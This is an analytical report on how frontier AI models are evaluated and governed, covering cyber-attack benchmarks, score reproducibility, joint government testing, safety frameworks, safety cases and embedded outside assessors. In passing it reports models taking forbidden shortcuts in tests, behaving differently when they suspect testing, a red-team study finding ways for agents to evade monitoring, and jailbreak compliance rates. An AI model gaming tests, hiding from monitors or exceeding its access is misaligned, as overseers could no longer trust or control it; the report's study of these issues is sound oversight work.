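OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level. A model at that level may go on sale if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but here too there is no agreed figure. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one request in 12 got past the model's own refusals, although other filters and monitoring might have stopped it. The framework does not specify whether that rate is low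 enough.

Astra also seems to have reached the top of OpenAI's scale. The European code requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, but the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework has the same definition as Critical. The critical review of the April 2025 framework described this threshold as sounding "extremely high", and a model reached it within a year and a half. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

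Treating a threshold as crossed when the developer is unsure protects the public only if the developer tests hard enough to find reasons for doubt. Suppose Corvane gives its model ten minutes for each practice attack, and the model fails every time. The company might sincerely conclude that the model is far below the threshold, even though the same model might succeed half the time with better tools and a day for each attack. OpenAI allows for this by treating the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it still has to decide how far above that bound the real capability might be.

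## Whether two evaluators get the same result

Corvane's threshold of 50% on a practice network is useful to reviewers only if they and the company get about the same score for the same model. In 2024, American and British government testers' scores differed by more than nine points out of 100 on a simple reading test.

### What can change a score

Evaluators test a model through an evaluation harness, which consists of the software, tools, prompts and computing budget they give the model. They usually measure the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A run ends when the model uses up its budget, and an unfinished task counts as a failure.

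*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 leading models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with token budgets much larger than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens increased scores by 12 percentage points on average. On a test of medical conversations, an even larger increase in budget added only 0.3 points. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same correction for a small budget to every benchmark.

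Scores also depend on how many answers a model may submit. Allowing repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues tested this. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without feedback. Which version is fairer depends on the hazard. Someone who breaks into a network usually knows that it has worked, so feedback seems reasonable in a test of network attacks. It seems less reasonable in a test of medical diagnosis, because a patient who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis can't tell it whether the answer is correct.

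Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's full ability, for example by rewriting the instructions until the model does well. A company has little reason to try hard if a high score would mean paying for stronger safeguards.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of "simulation awareness" in some models' output during tests for fraud and data leaks. This could bias a result in either direction, since a model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it has concluded that the victims are not real.

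Models also sometimes break a test's rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs. If a model completes a task by a forbidden route, one evaluator might count it as a success and another as a failure, so they would report different scores from identical logs.

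### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether models can carry out a long attack by themselves. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

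A later AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports 6 completions in 10 attempts for Mythos Preview, twice the earlier result. This result is for a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, which Anthropic had given AISI under the same name. Even specialists can miss such differences. Anterola and colleagues list the newer checkpoint's 6 completions beside an average of 22 steps, which AISI reported for the older one.

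The results for GPT-5.5 are also hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues give 2 completions in 10, citing OpenAI's documentation, while AISI gives 3 in 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's chart shows "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so the two figures may be for different versions of the model.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate, even when the result is labelled perfectly. The table gives the exact 95% interval for each result, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with it.

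| Model | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, figure from OpenAI's documentation | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's figure | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The first row is probably the most important for safety. If a model's true success rate were 31%, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.69 to the tenth power, or about 2.5%, which is the conventional cut-off for each end of the interval. Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that would succeed almost one time in three. Anterola and colleagues, who build a threshold rule on this test, nonetheless list the success rate after 0 of 10 as below 5%. The upper end of an exact interval would fall below 5% only after 72 straight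 failures.

The number of runs can overstate the strength of the evidence. The same list shows Claude Opus 4.5 failing all 15 of its runs, but according to AISI only five of them had the full budget of 100 million tokens. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%.

The interval for 2 of 10 runs spans a factor of about 20, compared with the factor of ten that nuclear engineers reported for core damage frequency in 1992. More runs would narrow the interval, but slowly. Evaluators would need roughly 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 20% and 30%. At 100 million tokens a run, that is 29 billion tokens per model.

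The improvement from 3 to 6 completions could also be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, their nine successes would still split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. AISI has better evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger, because only the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps also helps, since it includes partial progress that a count of completed runs leaves out.

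The number of attempts may matter more to an attacker than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. An evaluator could honestly report either figure, and the choice would determine whether the model exceeded a 50% threshold.

### The budget for the network attack

Anterola and colleagues cite a finding that raising the budget for "The Last Ones" from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The original study came out before any model had finished the attack, so the improvement must be in steps completed, such as an increase from 10 steps to about 16.

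The finding also included no sign of a plateau, and AISI likewise found that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer checkpoint behaved differently. McFadyen and colleagues found that it levelled off within the budget at a high average, while three of the five models they examined on this test were still improving at the limit. (The fifth, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off too, probably because it had reached the end of its abilities.)

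If a model is still improving when it reaches the token limit, its score depends as much on the token budget as on the model. A government or a rich criminal group could pay for a billion tokens, while a teenager might struggle to pay for 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of success against budget instead of a single number. A reviewer could then look up the result at the budget of whichever attacker they were worried about.

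Newer models generally gain more from large budgets, so a budget that was generous for last year's model may be too small for this year's. Two evaluators who kept the budget fixed would agree, but both could underestimate how quickly the models were improving.

### Three joint exercises

According to AISI (2026), the safety institutes have tested models together through a network that now has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has published three joint exercises.

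The first, in October and November 2024, came closest to testing whether governments get the same result. American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and met weekly to compare notes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

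All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples. The teams shared their code and logs and found two reasons their scores differed. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the widest gap between teams fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

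On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the British team measured 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, while the Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving their prompt. No team had made a mistake, so debugging can't settle a difference like this. The Americans measured how the model does after an expert has worked on the instructions, while the other two teams measured how it does with ordinary ones.

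Encouragingly, three governments found the source of a disagreement within weeks and largely removed it, but they were working with an open model, school arithmetic and full access to one another's logs. A review team that questioned a company's result on a secret model would need the same access, and the company would have to agree to it.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers nine languages besides English, including Cantonese and Telugu.

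The third exercise tested agents. In its cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two unnamed open models, called E and F, on two benchmarks of practice break-ins: Cybench, with 40 tasks, and InterCode, with 79. They changed one setting at a time to see what mattered. Seah and colleagues report these effects:

- The benchmark mattered most. Model E solved about 68% of InterCode and 11% of Cybench.
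- Two alternative prompts made no significant difference, and neither did removing one of the models' tools, because the models found simple ways around the loss.
- Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens achieved almost nothing. Model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it often spent the tokens repeating itself.
- A higher "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the success of Model E but hardly affected Model F.

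The report's list of key findings has the last point backwards and names Model F as the sensitive model, so a reviewer who read only the summary would adjust the wrong one.

The small effect of the budget seems to conflict with the results from "The Last Ones", but the models and tasks were different. More time adds little when a weak model has no new approaches left to try, but it may let a strong model finish the task. Evaluators therefore need to recheck the budget's effect for each new model.

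Faults in the test also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or timeouts in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A stronger model might have got around these faults, so two evaluators with slightly different copies of the test could get different results for a weak model but the same result for a strong one.

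Another part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private data. Human annotators decided whether each response was safe, and two other AI models judged the same responses. In Farsi, the AI judges disagreed with the humans on 22% and 27% of cases. The report also gives two baseline pass rates for Model A in English, 57.1% from the Canadian team and 60% from the French team. The French team also ran its own variation of the test, which might explain the difference.

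These later exercises involved less independent replication than the word "joint" suggests. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests and sent the outputs to the other countries for annotation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the paper found no record that it ran a model. The United States did not take part in that exercise, although the testers used its version of Cybench.

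The network, whose initials are now NAAIMES, published a best-practice document in July 2026 with steps for running an evaluation, tracking the results and fixing errors (NAAIMES, 2026). Such guidance could prevent accidents like the mismatched length limits of 2024. It may be less able to settle how much effort evaluators should put into a prompt, because that depends on what they want to know.

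### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The evaluators in these exercises wanted to agree. On 30 September 2025, the American institute CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

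Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, rejected the evaluation as political. Hartford objected that it presented DeepSeek's models as a security risk without offering evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. This objection is mainly about what the numbers mean. A high compliance rate shows that a model is easy to misuse, which is a real hazard, but not that it works against its user.

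A Chinese institute could repeat part of the test, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models. It would need consent from OpenAI and Anthropic to test the closed American models in the comparison. It would also have reason to ask about the evaluator's motives. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, has said that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network as well as for sound measurement. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (November 2026) described growing doubts about an American testing centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports.

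None of this makes the 94% figure wrong, but a government that distrusts the evaluator will want to repeat the work. To do that, it needs the prompts, scoring rules and logs, which the three institutes shared freely in 2024.

### When a test stops distinguishing models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. In the joint exercise, the two open models solved only about one in ten Cybench tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% and ruled out the benchmark as a measure of risk.

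AISI has had this problem with its own shorter cybersecurity tasks, which it uses to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and completed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

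AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. Keeping it lets AISI compare new models with old ones. A reviewer may accept the underestimate of new models when measuring how fast models are improving, but should not accept it when deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

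Evaluators can make a benchmark easier or harder by changing which tasks they include, even if they keep its name. Anterola and colleagues report a top score of about 20% on all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, and 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own harness. Different models account for part of that gap, but readers can't tell how much from the two percentages alone.

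### Whether the test measures the hazard

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is named for. Two evaluators can get exactly the same result on a test that has very little to do with the hazard, just as two garages can measure the same smoke density from a diesel that emits too much nitrogen oxide.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the studies behind these benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the rest would have little way of knowing whether a difference between two scores was due to chance.

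"The Last Ones" resembles a real attack more closely than separate puzzles do, because the model has to connect dozens of steps. But the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says the result shows that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Using 6 in 10 as the chance of success when calculating expected harm would therefore produce a figure that looks precise but has no real basis.

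A low score can also be misleading. AISI designed "Cooling Tower" to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lead to the equipment, so the result is almost no evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

In the third joint exercise, Model B's pass rate on tasks involving sensitive information was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read the logs and concluded that the model was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, not better at preventing leaks. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

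AISI plans to add active defenders, monitoring and real-time responses to its simulated networks. The new scores should be more relevant to real attacks, but they will not be directly comparable with the 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 from the undefended network. Reviewers who want to follow a trend will have to run older models on the new networks too, which they can do only while developers keep those models available.

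## How AI can be reviewed against process standards

A reviewer who doubts a test score can still find out when the developer ran the test, who saw the result and what they did about it. Unlike the score, these facts don't change when someone rewrites a prompt. By late 2026, legislators, standards bodies and developers had written many rules that a review team could check these facts against.

### A process review step by step

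Suppose Corvane's safety framework commits the company to pause a training run whenever a high-priority alert from its monitoring software goes unanswered for 30 minutes. A visiting team could review that commitment in four steps:

1. The rule: the team takes the exact sentence from the version of the framework that applied in the months under review.
2. The evidence: it asks for the alert log, the training log and interviews with the staff who were on duty.
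3. The comparison: the logs contain 40 alerts in six months. Staff answered 37 in time. Training paused after two of the other three, but after the last one it ran for another five hours, because an engineer had switched the automatic pause off.
4. The finding: the team recommends that Corvane require a second person's approval before anyone can switch off the pause.

The team would learn much less from these logs about whether the monitor was set to detect the right things. If Corvane had set it to flag only blatant misbehaviour, a more sensitive setting might have produced 4,000 alerts in the same six months.

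The first step can also be difficult because developers rewrite their rules. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. A team that read only the final version would have had no threshold to compare Grok 4 with.

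### What reviewers can check without a hazard number

The simplest check is whether a developer ran its tests when it said it would. Of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Anthropic's tied testing both to fixed intervals and to growth in computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies had made little or no commitment about frequency, so a reviewer could find out when they tested but not whether they were late.

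Reviewers can also ask who has the power to stop a release. Most frameworks leave this unclear, so reviewers would have to find out from staff who could have stopped the last release and whether anyone tried.

Reviewers can check whether a company reported an incident on time by comparing dates. If Corvane discovered a reportable incident on 4 May and told California on 21 May, it missed the state's 15-day deadline by two days. Deciding whether the incident was reportable is harder and depends on the legal definitions of catastrophe.

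Finally, reviewers can check whether outsiders tested the safeguards, and on what terms. A questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release, with choices from less than a week to more than five weeks. It also asked whether evaluators could publish without the company's approval. The frameworks are weak on this point. Stelling and colleagues found that only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, described any outside check that their safeguards against misuse were sufficient, and both kept it at their own discretion. No company promised not to interfere with evaluators' findings.

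One completed review shows how useful such facts can be. For three weeks in 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) says the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made this change without anyone having to agree on how dangerous an unmonitored run was.

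For some risks, this kind of evidence may be better than a test score. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the break-in at Hugging Face arose long before any final model existed, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs.

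### The standards available

An international team could draw on at least six sets of rules:

| Standard | What the developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a management system for AI: set a policy, assess and treat risks, audit itself, correct faults | Private certifiers, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Write a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management and supply it to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office |
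| Hiroshima reporting framework 2.0 | Answer questions on seven themes; voluntary | Anyone who reads the published answers |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The state, with fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The state, with fines |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Duties similar to those in New York and California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Independent auditors, for the yearly audit |

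The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) is the source for the deadlines. It also says that the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits will probably be the closest thing in American law to an outside process review.

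None of the six sets a maximum level of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is the most general, because it applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI. A hospital that uses a chatbot to book appointments could hold the same certificate as the company that trained the chatbot. OpenAI lists the standard among those that informed its governance framework.

Under California's law, a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their broader commitments separate from their compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Of Anthropic's two documents, Stelling and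 colleagues graded the voluntary one because it was more comprehensive.

A standard that requires a company to "assess risks" leaves an inspector with little to compare. The Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, wants to fill this gap with open specifications that turn international standards into practical assessment criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that the specifications will be modular, so outsiders can separately check a model, the computers it runs on and the product built around it, and reuse the evidence. If Corvane sold its model to 50 hospitals, one assessment of the model could serve all of them. OpenAI helped found Appia, though, so at least one company that needs assessing has a say in the criteria.

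### The first reports under the second Hiroshima framework

The Hiroshima framework is already producing material that an international team could read. The OECD built it at the request of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, so that organisations could report how they follow the group's code of conduct for advanced AI. Organisations submitted 25 reports under the first version in 2025. The OECD launched the second version in May 2026 and received 31 reports between June and September, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026).

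The new version combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice, such as using incident reports to identify risks, and then read how each one does it. In one example from the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation ticked "yes" for using incident reports. It listed its measures of risk as the frequency of flagged outputs, differences in performance between demographic groups, expert judgement and stakeholder feedback. It gave no values for any of them and referred to its system cards and published research for some of the methods.

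Such a report resembles the document package that a nuclear plant sends to an IAEA team before a visit. The package helps the team decide where to look, but it does not replace the visit. A company could tick "incident reports" whether its engineers read every report the same day or nobody has read one for months. The rise from 25 reports to 31 need not mean that more frontier developers are taking part, because the OECD simplified the form to attract smaller firms and companies that use AI without training it.

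### How 12 safety frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far of frontier developers' commitments. Most of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from a framework for AI that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and applied them to the 12 developers that had published a safety framework after the Seoul summit. They scored each developer on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher scored three of the assessment's four parts, a second scored the governance part, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

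| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
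| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copies its peers' best practice on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company can take its governance from older industries, but that the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This supports the case for process review. An AI company can appoint a senior risk officer today, as any bank can, but the median score for having one was zero.

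The risk tolerance criterion shows how the grading worked. Meta earned 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI earned 50% for giving a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but it gave no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind earned 10% for the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm", which it did not define. No company combined a severity with a probability.

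The scores measure what companies promise in published documents, so a careful company that publishes little scores lower than a careless one with a detailed document. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The study also gives a company credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to be useful, and for hiring an auditor even if the auditor is incompetent. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's framework scored highest, but the company replaced it in February 2026.

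### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders need access to a company's records and staff to find out whether it keeps its promises. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

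OpenAI published its own terms in stages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes four areas of work and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
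| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | METR sets priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, no payment, one public report |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside | Problems that show up in a model's internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

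Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, may use a handful of models, read the models' raw written reasoning, and examine transcripts from earlier training runs. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, but Transluce can tell readers if the redactions affected its conclusions. The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee will get an unredacted copy.

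Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model's access to outside systems during a test led OpenAI to tighten its controls in August. Under these terms, the public would not learn from Transluce about a similar problem in another unreleased model.

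Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts its conversations with staff and what it can publish from them. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a team ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, under a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an engineer who is not on a list of approved contacts, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

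Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees show reviewers what the reviewers have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, though he doubts whether Goodfire's role amounts to more than contract work. He thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

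Access to staff matters because some problems don't appear in the records. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. A team that checked only whether the 12 reports existed would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

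Unclear rules can also discourage the conversations that reviewers need. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. They say that conduct that had been normal a month earlier became grounds for dismissal, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A review team could check part of this complaint, without deciding who was right about the dismissals, by asking for the written rules on contact with outsiders and the date they took effect.

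The assessors have begun to write process standards for themselves. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for independent AI evaluation. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* says AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. If several assessors report their conditions this way, readers can at least compare how much each company let its assessors see.

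### Safety cases as a middle form

A safety case lies between a process standard and an outcome standard. The developer has to argue for an outcome, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, but it chooses the argument and the evidence. Corvane might claim that its agents cannot escape during training because the test environment has no connection to the internet, monitors watch every run, and staff can stop a run within 30 minutes. A reviewer could refute that argument by finding an unmonitored group of computers, without measuring anything. But to accept the case, the reviewer would need some idea of what "safe enough" means.

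OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training in September 2026. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complications that make the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. They require documents covering how the company trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it, and monitors it. A colleague from outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody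 acknowledges a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to publish its conclusions and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them.

Much of this is easy to review. A team could ask for the dissent report on each of the last five runs, compare its date with the start of training, and read the response. If none of the five reports raised an objection, the exercise might have become a formality. But the guidelines don't specify how much risk should lead to a veto, so two careful chief scientists could reach opposite decisions on the same documents.

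Specialists in conventional safety engineering think AI researchers have borrowed only part of the safety case method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In that tradition, engineers start the case when they begin a design and revise it until they retire the system. Most researchers working on AI safety cases instead ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and rely on tests that found no problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development and not just because test planes didn't crash. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a way to approve a decision somebody has already made.

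OpenAI's guidelines address some of this, because they apply during training and require an internal critic. Feakins and colleagues might still object to a safety case for each training run. They criticise an earlier proposal for a separate "pretraining" case, arguing that the stages of development affect one another. They also note that British defence authorities considered and rejected "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. OpenAI's dissent report looks rather similar to a risk case, although it supplements the safety case and doesn't replace it.

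In ordinary safety engineering, preparing a safety case includes setting an acceptable level of risk. Developers who adopt the full method will therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that process standards let them postpone.

### Equal compliance, unequal risk

Suppose Corvane's framework requires three safeguards once a model can solve 50% of the tasks in a practice network, while a competitor's framework requires them at 90%. Each company builds a model that solves 80%. Without safeguards, each model would add $400 million a year to the expected harm from network attacks, and each safeguard would halve the remaining harm.

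Corvane releases its model with only two of the three safeguards, which adds $100 million of harm. It has broken its own framework and could be fined up to $1 million under Californian law. The competitor releases its model with none of the safeguards, which adds $400 million of harm, but it has kept every promise it made. A process review, like the law, would find against Corvane and clear the competitor, even though the competitor is more dangerous.

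Reviewers can reduce this problem by grading the promises as well as checking them. Stelling and colleagues gave low scores to phrases such as "may consider", which are the safest for a company to write if the state can fine it for breaking its promises. A team could also tell the competitor that its threshold was much higher than Corvane's, since comparing two companies requires no common limit. This comparison would work only if both thresholds referred to the same test, and it wouldn't establish whether Corvane's was low enough.

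Grading also relies on an unstated risk criterion. Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was for managing risk, and gave the four parts of the assessment equal weight. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall, but if governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

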